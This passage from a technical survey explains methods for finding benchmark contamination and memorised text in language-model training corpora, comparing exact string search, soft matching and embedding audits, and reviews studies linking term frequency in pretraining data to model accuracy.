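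Looser matching also returns text that differs in important details. One of Peng and colleagues' matches pairs the heading of a court judgment against Thomas Johnson with the heading of another against John Mowad Johnson. The model may have learned the layout from such pages, but the match doesn't show where it got the name. Because the method ignores word order, it would treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as identical if they were long enough to index.

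Near-copies matter because models can learn a passage from them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) put ten copies of an artificial passage into a model's training data and measured how well a test could tell that the model had seen it. The score is an AUC, the probability that the test ranks a passage from the training data above one from outside, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.90 with exact copies, 0.87 with four tokens replaced in each copy, and 0.68 with about a third of the tokens replaced. All three were higher than the 0.59 for a passage that occurred just once, unaltered. An exact search for the original passage would miss most of the text the model learned it from.

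Some tools tolerate reformatting but are designed to exclude paraphrases. FindMyText, which Olsen and colleagues built to trace copyrighted text, ignores punctuation, hashes every run of four words and keeps the lowest hash in each window of six consecutive hashes. Any two texts that share nine consecutive words therefore always share a stored hash. The program then looks for at least five shared hashes in the same order and with similar spacing in both texts.

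Olsen and colleagues tested FindMyText on copied passages of about half a page, which they had reformatted and mixed with unrelated text. The tool also had to reject documents that they had paraphrased, shuffled or broken up until no long copied stretch remained. On Wikipedia articles, FindMyText reached an AUC of 0.998. BM25 scored 0.066 and embedding search 0.000, because they ranked the altered documents above the true copies almost every time. The rejected paraphrases may be the most useful results for someone who wants to know what could have taught a model a fact.

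### Soft pattern matching

Another approach keeps the order of the query but lets each word match others with similar meanings. SoftMatcha, a program by Deguchi and colleagues, uses a vector for each word in its vocabulary. Given the query "the jazz musician", it first collects words whose vectors are close enough to each query word's, such as "a" for "the", "blues" for "jazz", and "pianist" or "singer" for "musician". It then uses an inverted index to find places where one word from each group appears consecutively in the query's order, including "a jazz pianist" and "a blues singer". The search is fast because the program compares vectors only within the vocabulary, not across the whole corpus. On 3.4 billion words of English Wikipedia, a search took 0.098 seconds, compared with 0.005 seconds for exact matching.

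Deguchi and colleagues searched for "homemade bombs" and got 107 exact matches and 1,473 soft matches, in which words only need to have similar vectors. The soft matches included "home-made grenades", which an exact search would miss, but also "homemade missiles". Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors even when they mean opposite things, so "John was born in" also matches "Edward had died in".

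SoftMatcha's index would need about 20 terabytes of working memory for a trillion tokens, so Yoneda and colleagues based SoftMatcha 2 on a suffix array, which can stay on disk. A suffix array looks up one string at a time, and a ten-word query with three choices per word would require 59,049 lookups. Most combinations of words never occur in the corpus, so the program avoids most of these lookups by building the strings one word at a time. For "olympics gold medal", it lists words similar to "olympics", extends each with words similar to "gold", and drops every pair that doesn't occur in the corpus before going on to "medal".

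SoftMatcha 2 also allows extra or missing words, with a small penalty for words such as "the" and a larger one for informative words. For strings of equal length, it calculates similarity as

$$1-\log_{\beta}\Big(1+\sum_i\big(\beta^{\,1-c_i}-1\big)\Big)$$

where *cᵢ* is the cosine similarity of the *i*th pair of words and β is 10,000. The result stays close to the worst pair. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63 and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, which gives about 0.62 for the whole phrase.

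On all 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, 95% of soft searches finished within 0.28 seconds. The index is 21.6 terabytes, including the text, and accepts queries of up to 12 tokens. Of the 400 phrases from Gemini, 2.3% still had no match. However, many of the additional matches have a different meaning. For "olympics gold medalist", the program ranks "olympics silver medalist" (84.8%) above the spelling variant "olympic gold medallist" (82.0%).

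Yoneda and colleagues also searched FineWeb-Edu for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. They split each question into pieces of ten tokens and flagged it if at least 80% of the pieces had a match. Exact matching flagged 338 questions and soft matching another 36. They read all 36 and judged 29 to be real matches, of which 18 had the same meaning as the corpus text and 11 had the same template but different numbers. Many of the 18 differed from the corpus by little more than a comma or a small word. One had "likelihood of burnout" where the corpus had "risk of burnout".

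The program found equivalents in the corpus for 29 more questions, but it may have missed others because it still needs the words to line up almost one for one. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge that it can't match "U.S." with "United States". The angling guide's sentence would be even harder to match, since it shares little with "Velmora lies on the river Tesk" except the two names.

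## Searching the same corpus by wording and by meaning

To find out how much a string search misses, researchers have to search the same corpus a second way and compare the results. Most start from benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Benchmarks supply thousands of fixed texts to look for, and developers have a practical reason to look for them, because test questions in the training data, known as contamination, can make a model seem more capable than it is.

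### Verbatim copies

String matching finds exact copies with little compute, and training data contains many of them. Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to check 24 benchmarks against three large corpora. They split each question into overlapping runs of 50 characters, one starting at every word, and calculated the share of runs that appear in the corpus. They called a question "dirty" if the share was at least 80% and "suspicious" if it was between 20% and 80%. Twelve benchmarks had non-trivial contamination, and most of the contaminated questions appeared together with the correct answer. SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, had the highest contamination, at 40%. For reading comprehension tests, however, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage instead of the question, and a model taking the test gets the passage in its prompt anyway.

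A few changed words can make this measure miss a match. In a 40-word question whose words average five letters, changing one word in the middle breaks about nine of the 32 runs, which lowers the share of matching runs to 72% and moves the question from dirty to suspicious. Changing four evenly spaced words breaks every run, so the question counts as clean.

Developers run similar scans to remove benchmark questions before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one of the most thorough scans. It looks for runs of eight tokens that a training document shares with a benchmark item, extends each match as far as possible, and scores the overlap, giving rare wording more weight. The developers removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher. They found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, most of them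 near-exact copies. MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of knowledge, accounted for 85% of the matches. In the worst-affected dataset, only 0.026% of documents matched.

The developers acknowledge that their scan can't find paraphrased or translated items. This is a large gap for their corpus, because about 10 trillion of its tokens are synthetic (generated by other models), and the developers list synthetic data built from benchmark problems as one source of contamination.

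String matching also returns false hits. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic model, used the same scanning software after merging variant spellings of Arabic letters. In the data for one training stage, 111,089 lines matched a benchmark, but 95,400 of them (86%) matched only text too generic to identify a test item.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Yang, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) first showed that reworded test questions get past string matching, in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They found such questions in open training corpora. They also trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on data containing reworded test questions, and the models did better on the original questions.

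Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a larger corpus for semantic duplicates, which are training items equivalent in content to a test question but worded differently. They chose Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, because its training data is also public. Their search had three stages:

1. They took a 1% random sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data (the later material that teaches a model to follow instructions), about 260 gigabytes in total. They cut the text into chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens and computed a vector for each, which took two days on eight graphics processors.
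2. They calculated the cosine similarity between each benchmark problem and every chunk. From the closest 0.1% in each of five datasets, they took either the top 100 matches or a random 100.
3. They asked a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, whether each pair was a duplicate. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs that the first had accepted.

To check the first judge, they labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they labelled exact or equivalent, and at most 5.5% of those they labelled non-duplicates. It did worse when the training text posed a more general problem that included the test problem. It missed 16.5% of such pairs for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and 30.4% for CodeForces, a set of competition problems.

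One of the pairs they found for MBPP concerns flattening a list, which means turning something like [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]:

| | MBPP problem | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure" | A comment inside the program describes the input as "a list that may contain other lists" |
| Method | Stores unfinished lists on a stack, takes elements from the end and reverses the result | Calls the same function again on every inner list |
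| Typical line | `c_num = stack.pop()` | `flattened_list.extend(flatten_nested_list(element))` |

The two programs do the same job, but they share only fragments such as `if isinstance(`, so a search for shared runs of eight or thirteen tokens would not match them.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among the top 100 matches from each dataset. So did 75.9% of CodeForces problems, with easier problems more likely to have one. The closest matches alone included a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems. By comparison, the K2-Horizon scan found just 24 documents matching MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, in a much larger body of text. The corpora and definitions differ, so the two results can't be expressed as a ratio, but they illustrate how different the results of searching by wording and by meaning can be.

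Spiesberger and colleagues then applied several decontamination procedures to the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. These included the procedures that Anthropic, OpenAI and the Allen Institute have described, along with some standard alternatives. The table gives the share of pairs that each procedure would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character substring match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
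| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Full Olmo 3 procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Full Claude Opus 4.5 procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-gram overlap | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Detection of copied code | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, similarity of 0.8 or more | not run | 0.20% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These results weaken an argument in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which compares models trained on text chosen by a filter with models trained on randomly chosen text. To rule out contamination, the paper removes test items that share a run of 13 words with the corpus. In one corpus, this removes 161 of 36,934 items and changes the filter's advantage from 3.11 to 3.16 percentage points, which is good evidence that verbatim leaks don't explain the advantage. The paper also concludes that a model "cannot have memorized" test items if its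 training pool has no overlap with the benchmark. But the filter could have selected more paraphrased test items than random selection would, and a search for 13-word matches would miss nearly all of them.

In the most serious leak that Spiesberger and colleagues found, Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported a score. For grids of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70%. The developers used this data late in training to reward correct answers. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues consider the leak a likely cause. They found the copies through embedding search, but an exact search for the puzzles would have found them with far less computation. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

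A scan can miss such copies because it covers the wrong data or is set up incorrectly. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a scan that focused on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, because models seem to memorise the most near the end of training. The first version of the scan failed to remove SQuAD questions because of a preprocessing fault.

### Weaknesses in the audit

The low percentages in the table don't measure the recall of string matching on raw web text. The Olmo team had already used string matching to remove benchmark questions from some of the data, so the audit partly tests string matching on duplicates it had already missed. Spiesberger and colleagues also tested only pairs that embedding search had ranked near the top. The comparison therefore omits any duplicate that string search would have found but embedding search ranked low, perhaps because the question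 took up two lines of a 2,000-token chunk.

The headline figures count any problem with at least one duplicate, so errors by the judge could inflate them. For MBPP, the first judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs. If its errors were independent, 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false duplicate 99% of the time. The second judge must have removed some of these, but the published error rates cover only the first. The MBPP result probably holds, because Spiesberger and colleagues still found a duplicate for 90% of problems when they checked only the closest match in each of the five datasets. With a 4.5% error rate, five unrelated candidates would produce a false duplicate for only about 21% of problems. The CodeForces figure is less likely to be inflated in this way, because the judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs in the hand-labelled set.

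Searching only a sample can also cause the opposite error, missing duplicates that are in the full pretraining corpus. If that corpus contained 50 duplicates of a problem, a random 1% sample would include none of them about 60% of the time. The audit found no duplicates of MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries, but the full corpus may still contain some.

The definition of a duplicate matters more than either. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text if learning to solve the problem in it is enough to solve the test problem. They sorted 2,350 of their confirmed pairs by type:

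| Relation of the training text to the test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same task in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite version of the task | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general task | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different task, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

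The first four rows, which cover the same task in other words or another language, add up to 27% for CodeForces and 30% for MBPP. Most of the other pairs resemble practice exercises more than leaked questions. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string, while its supposed duplicate asks for the part of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Counting each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but a student who noticed this would usually get credit for understanding. The 27% and 30% figures are therefore better for judging whether test questions leaked. The broader figures, which include the other pairs, are more relevant to whether the corpus could have taught the model a method, although even a close match may teach it badly. The audit pairs an MBPP problem about the volume of a sphere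 with a C function that computes `(4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3)`. C rounds 4/3 down to 1, so the function's answer is a quarter too small.

Nearly word-for-word copies make up 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs, but all the decontamination methods together removed only 10.9%. String matching therefore misses some duplicates even under a strict definition of duplicate.

### Fine-tuning on duplicates

An audit can't show whether duplicates improve a model's performance. To test this, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, giving it a short extra round of training. They split each benchmark in half and trained the model on duplicates of one half, with worked answers from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a control benchmark from a similar field. For comparison, they also trained it on the non-duplicate corpus texts whose vectors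 were closest to the benchmark questions.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For MuSR, the semantic duplicates are new stories built on the same logic. For ZebraLogic, they are paraphrases, and for MBPP, they are reworded tasks with different programs.

| Benchmark | Extra training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
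| | Semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | Similar texts | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

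Training on semantic duplicates of MuSR questions improved the model's score as much as training on exact copies, and the model improved equally on questions whose duplicates it had never seen. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, a gain that extends to other questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. This also makes text search harder, because if training on one murder mystery helps a model solve another, the training text that raised its score on a question may be neither an exact nor a semantic duplicate of that question.

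The results on the other two benchmarks are less clear. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and duplicates with shuffled clues and replaced categories lowered the score to about 28% on both halves. On MBPP, the gain of 7.2 points on unseen questions is only about one and a half standard errors. The gain was larger on the control, HumanEval, which is a different set of programming problems, so the model seems to have learned something broader than the benchmark from the duplicates.

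Some of the improvement may also come from the worked answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on MuSR. When Spiesberger and colleagues replaced its worked answers with ones from a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, the score after training on exact duplicates was 82.5% instead of 87.1%. The trained model may therefore have learned a good way to reason about murder mysteries from these answers, which would explain why it improved equally on both halves.

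Flat scores on the controls are weak evidence that nothing transferred. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR. Guessing on TrueDetective gives about 24%, so a small improvement in reasoning might not show. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles.

The similar texts produced no clear gain on any benchmark and lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14 points. This result supports the claim that a shared topic isn't enough, but the experiment is a poor test for MuSR because even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4.

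Spiesberger and colleagues also ran an experiment with what they considered a realistic dose of duplicates. In the MBPP audit, about 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to each problem were duplicates, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 texts. They added duplicates of half the MuSR questions to ordinary instruction data at that rate, four per question, and trained three base models on the mixture for ten passes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training.

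| Model | Half of MuSR | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on exact copies let the two Qwen models answer nearly every seen question, while training on semantic duplicates gave smaller gains that extended to the unseen half of the questions. For Olmo 3, part of the gap on unseen questions arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

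Four duplicates per question is realistic, but the total for the benchmark is not. With 125 questions duplicated, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data, although the audit had found none in Olmo 3's corpus. The model also saw each duplicate ten times. The experiment shows that text string matching would miss can raise a score by 10 or 11 points, but it doesn't show that such text raised the published scores of Olmo 3 or any other model.

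### Reworded output and renamed code

The same problem arises when a researcher starts from a model's output instead of a test question. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied how much post-training data models repeat. They prompted OLMo 2 with only the markers that open a user's turn in a conversation, which developers introduce only in post-training. The model produced questions and answers like those in its post-training data.

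Barbero and colleagues compared 100,000 of these outputs with the 939,000 examples from one stage of post-training. They first used the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. They converted it into a similarity score:

$$1-\frac{\text{distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

With string matching at a similarity threshold of 0.9, which Google's developers had used for Gemini 2.5, almost nothing counted as memorised. Embeddings suggested a much higher rate, and Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts memorisation by at least a factor of ten. In one example, the model generated a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, with five possible answers. A training example had the same question and correct answer (5184) and nearly the same explanation, but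 different wrong answers. The pair scored 0.699 by Levenshtein similarity and 0.986 by embedding similarity.

That example is hard to dismiss, but the factor of ten depends on what the researchers counted as a match. They set the embedding threshold of 0.95 by hand after reading samples. They also counted patterns and templates as memorisation, so some matches may show only that the model had learned what a typical exam question looks like. Their estimate is also for a small post-training dataset, which models may repeat more readily than ordinary web pages.

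In a separate test, Barbero and colleagues collected about 930,000 outputs, filtered them with another model, and used them to train a smaller version of OLMo 2. It did about as well on most benchmarks as a version trained on the original data, but scored 50% rather than 66% on following instructions. The outputs therefore kept much of the original examples' value for training, even though they rarely matched those examples closely as strings.

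Changing names in computer code is enough to break an exact match. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, wanted to find the source of code that a model had adapted to a user's project. They simulated this adaptation by altering fragments of real programs. Each word of more than three characters that occurred at least three times had a 20% chance of being replaced throughout by a random string.

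A fragment with *k* such words stays intact with probability 0.8ᵏ, which is 33% for five words and 11% for ten. Longer fragments tend to contain more of these words, so they are less likely to stay intact. Replacing even one name can split a fragment into short pieces. If a one-token name occurs three times at even intervals in a 60-token fragment, replacing it leaves four pieces of about 14 tokens. OLMoTrace, which looks for the longest verbatim matches, could still find those pieces, but short runs of code often occur in many unrelated programs. Gurioli and colleagues consider such exact-match methods too sensitive to small changes for tracing adapted code.

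Their own system uses embeddings to pick the 100 programs most similar to the query, then ranks these by the short character sequences they share with it. They compared it with Winnowing, a standard method for detecting plagiarised code that uses only the shared sequences. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which gives a search 1 point if the true source comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the points. Among 100,000 programs, the two methods did about equally well on renamed fragments of 30 tokens, and their system did up to 5.4% better on those of 60 tokens or more.

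Gurioli and colleagues left out of their test programs that do the same thing in a different way, such as the two that flatten a list, because a generated fragment of that kind may draw on many sources, leaving no single right answer. Their results therefore measure how well a search traces a copied program more than how well it finds everything a model could have learned to write it from.

### Close vectors without shared content

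Embedding search has the opposite problem, since it can return texts that look alike but have different content. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often this happened in 128,408 pairs of test problems and training texts. Below a cosine similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, but even above 0.8, only 60–85% of pairs were duplicates.

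One CodeForces problem asks for the shortest string that contains one given string intact and the letters of another in order, possibly with gaps. Its near neighbour in the training data asks for the fewest letters that must be deleted from the ends of two strings to make them equal. Both problems start with two strings of lowercase Latin letters and ask for a minimum, but solving the second means finding the longest unbroken piece the strings share, which doesn't solve the first. For ZebraLogic, most close matches that weren't copies were far easier puzzles of the same type.

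A high similarity score also doesn't always indicate a close match. When Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 only the start-of-document marker, the closest post-training example to each output still had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.892 when they added the user-turn marker. On that scale, 0.8 would be an unremarkable score, whereas in the CodeForces and MBPP audit most pairs above 0.8 were duplicates. A threshold chosen for one embedding model therefore can't be used for another. The code-embedding method in the table of decontamination results also used a threshold of 0.8, and it caught only 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates.

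The judge's sorting of the candidates is also uncertain, because the line between a duplicate and a related problem isn't sharp. One test problem, from CodeForces, asks for the fewest colours needed to paint a set of numbered points so that no two points share a colour if the XOR of their numbers (a bit-by-bit comparison) is prime. A training text asks the same about points whose numbers differ by a prime, and solves it by colouring each point by its number's remainder when divided by 4. The audit classed the two as related, not as duplicates. But the same colouring also works for the test problem, because the XOR of two numbers with the same remainder is always a multiple of 4, which can't be prime.

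*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes how the developers searched their post-training data for matches with 30 benchmarks. They used two similarity measures to find candidates and had a language model verify each one. They removed 20,671 samples, which made up only about 0.09% of the data but matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions.

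## Studies that correlate match counts with performance

A search may return thousands of matches for one test question and only three for another. Several research groups have used this variation to study where abilities come from. They count something in the corpus, such as a number, a pair of names or a short phrase, and check whether the model answers more accurately when the count is higher. This takes no retraining, so it works even for very large models if their corpus is public. It also tolerates an imperfect search, because a search that misses half the relevant documents for every question still ranks the questions correctly by number of matches.

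### Number frequency and arithmetic

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B, an open model trained on the Pile. They asked it to add and multiply pairs of numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50. They counted how often each first number occurs in the Pile, and how often it occurs within a five-word window of the correct answer. Their main measure, the performance gap, is the model's accuracy on the most frequent tenth of cases minus its accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

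In a harder version, they replaced "plus" or "times" with "#", so the model had to work out the operation from worked examples in the prompt. These are the results with 16 worked examples:

| Task | Average accuracy (%) | Gap by frequency of the first number (points) | Gap by frequency of the first number near the answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 40.9 | 73.3 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 88.6 | 16.4 | 31.0 |
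| Multiplication written with "#" | 11.0 | 39.6 | 42.6 |
| Addition written with "#" | 26.2 | 38.5 | 49.9 |

Even the rarer numbers in the test occur millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to multiply should do about equally well with all of them.

The numbers below 100 that appear most often in pretraining data are probably also the small and round ones, and 2 × 37 is easier than 87 × 37 for anyone. This could account for much of the gap in multiplication accuracy between frequent and rare numbers. Size and roundness can't explain why GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, though 24 may be easier because it has more small factors. Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim.

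They also tested conversions between units of time. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and with 16 examples GPT-J did it perfectly, so there was no gap. With two examples, its accuracy was 76.5% and the gap was 39 points. A gap has to disappear once a model gets everything right, so its absence with 16 examples doesn't show that frequency never mattered.

OpenAI argued that GPT-3 had not memorised its additions, because few of them occurred in its training data. The results weaken this argument. Razeghi and colleagues point out that accuracy can depend on much simpler patterns than the full sum, including how common a single number is. But this dependence doesn't show that the model memorised answers, since it may have learned a method that works better with numbers that are common in its training data.

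*Snoopy* (Razeghi, Mekala and colleagues, 2022) presents an online tool that makes the same comparison for more than 20 benchmarks. In the paper's demonstration, GPT-J classified the sentiment of sentences containing "he" more accurately than those containing "she", but two other benchmarks showed no such difference. The tool leaves out any term that occurs fewer than 100 times in the Pile, so it can't be used for a name as obscure as Velmora.

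### Facts and linked entities

Numbers are easy to count because they have few spellings, but facts are harder because they can be worded in many ways. For example, a page about Dante's birth in Florence might call him "Alighieri" instead of "Dante".

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by counting entities instead of strings. They used software that links each name in a text to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both the answer and the question's main entity. They relied on an earlier finding that when a text mentions the subject and object of a fact together, it often states the fact. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

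Kandpal and colleagues found that language models answered questions much more accurately when more pretraining documents mentioned both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. The pattern was the same in other models and on a second set of questions.

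This count would include the angling guide about Velmora, but perhaps also the railway timetable. To measure the method's precision, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 questions and read one counted document for each. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained some relevant information, and 40% contained none.

The program treats the entity that most often occurs with the answer as the question's main entity, which may cause some errors. For example, TriviaQA has a question about which New York building a certain architect designed, and the answer is the Chrysler Building. The program would probably choose New York over the architect and then count many pages that don't mention him.

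Kandpal and colleagues do not report recall. Their count misses documents that refer to Dante only as "the poet", names that the database lacks, and facts split between two pages. It also misses translations, because they processed only the English part of BLOOM's multilingual corpus.

The most important omission is questions with a count of zero, which Kandpal and colleagues discarded because a zero was probably a linking error. That is sensible for studying the overall trend, but it means the study can't show how often models answer questions for which a search finds nothing.

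Questions about obscure facts might also be harder for reasons unrelated to training. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by having people answer the second set of questions with the background text available. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and so did models that were given the relevant paragraph. The obscure questions are therefore not harder to understand, though they could still be harder to answer from memory.

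More recent work treats the weakness on rare facts as established. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write that larger models do better on average but still fail on rare and specialised knowledge, and that researchers understand these failures poorly. Their paper organises earlier findings and does not measure the effect again. *CoLoTa* (2025) introduces a dataset for testing commonsense reasoning about obscure entities, because earlier studies had concentrated on recalling facts.

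### Phrase pairs across question and answer

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, applied pair counting to tasks without a named subject and answer. They took short phrases from each question and its correct answer, and kept pairs whose vectors were similar. In translation, for example, one pair was "stabilization of the financial" and "estabilización del sector financiero". They then used WIMBD to count the documents that contain both phrases, however far apart, and calculated

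$$P(\text{answer phrase}\mid\text{question phrase})=\frac{\text{documents containing both phrases}}{\text{occurrences of the question phrase}}$$

If the question phrase "town of Velmora" occurs 40 times in the corpus and 10 documents contain both that phrase and the answer phrase "Tesk", the ratio is 0.25. Wang and colleagues compared these ratios with the probabilities the model gives to the same answer phrases. They call the rank correlation between the two "distributional memorization". It is high when the model gives higher probability to answers that appear more often with the question in the corpus.

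They tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, with up to 12 billion parameters. In the larger models, performance rose with the number of matching pairs on all four benchmarks, but the models' probabilities followed the counts on only two:

| Task | Do the model's probabilities follow the pair counts? | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Yes, with a correlation above 0.35 | Stronger |
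| MMLU, knowledge subjects | Yes, with a correlation above 0.25 | Weaker |
| MMLU, reasoning subjects | Yes, but generally less than for knowledge subjects | Weaker |
| WMT (translation) | No significant correlation | More phrase pairs that never occur in the corpus |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | No significant correlation | More disagreement with the counts |

Even for trivia the relation is modest, since a rank correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks. Wang and colleagues also predicted the models' probabilities from the longest exact match in the Pile, as infini-gram does, but these predictions were never better than those from the pair counts. On three of the benchmarks, they estimated training influence for 50 documents per question and found that documents with both phrases had more estimated influence than those with only the answer phrase. A search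 for one continuous string would miss many documents in which the two phrases are far apart.

Wang and colleagues interpret a lack of correlation as evidence of generalisation, but it could also mean that they counted the wrong phrases. They acknowledge that the results depend heavily on how they select the pairs. The evidence on mathematics is especially weak because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, which left little successful reasoning to explain. Wang and colleagues had to score how closely the models' working resembled the reference solutions.

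Their data also show how match counts can correlate with something other than exposure. The translation results compare six languages, from Hungarian with the fewest matching pairs to French with the most, and French is much closer to English than Hungarian is. On MMLU, the small models scored below 10% on questions with around 150 matching pairs, although guessing would give 25%. Wang and colleagues found that more of these questions involved reasoning or mathematics.

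They also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt's instructions to use phrases that were either common or rare in the corpus. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model answered 28.7% of trivia questions correctly with common phrasing and 23.2% with rare phrasing. On GSM8K it scored 2.7% with common phrasing and 2.8% with rare phrasing, a difference of one or two problems. Each figure comes from a single prompt, and the prompts also differ in ways other than how common their phrases are.

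### Overall similarity to the corpus

Counting pairs requires knowing which pairs to count. A more general approach is to measure how closely a whole test resembles the training text, on the assumption that models do better on familiar material. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) tested this assumption on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of tests. The paper compared the tasks with the Pile, which was used to train Pythia, and with C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl that Google used to train its T5 models. Flan-T5 is a version of T5 trained further on more than 1,800 tasks.

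The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the models' scores on prompts without worked examples. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so low perplexity suggests familiar text.

| Measure | Expected sign | Pythia-6.9B | T5 XL | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in frequencies of two-word sequences | − | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
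| MAUVE, which compares two sets of vectors | + | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Cosine similarity to the closest document | + | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Average cosine similarity to the closest 1,000 documents | + | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Perplexity of the question | − | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity of the correct answer | − | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.21 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant after Yauney and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. With only 16 tasks, however, a correlation needed an absolute value of about 0.72 to be significant, so the study could detect only a very strong relation. The correlation for Flan-T5, −0.67, had the expected sign and fell just short of that threshold.

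The comparison within a task is more persuasive because it doesn't mix easy tasks with hard ones. Questions Pythia answered correctly were no closer to their nearest document in the Pile than questions it got wrong. One reason may be that a close vector often belongs to a text on the same topic but with different content, as Spiesberger and colleagues found in their audit.

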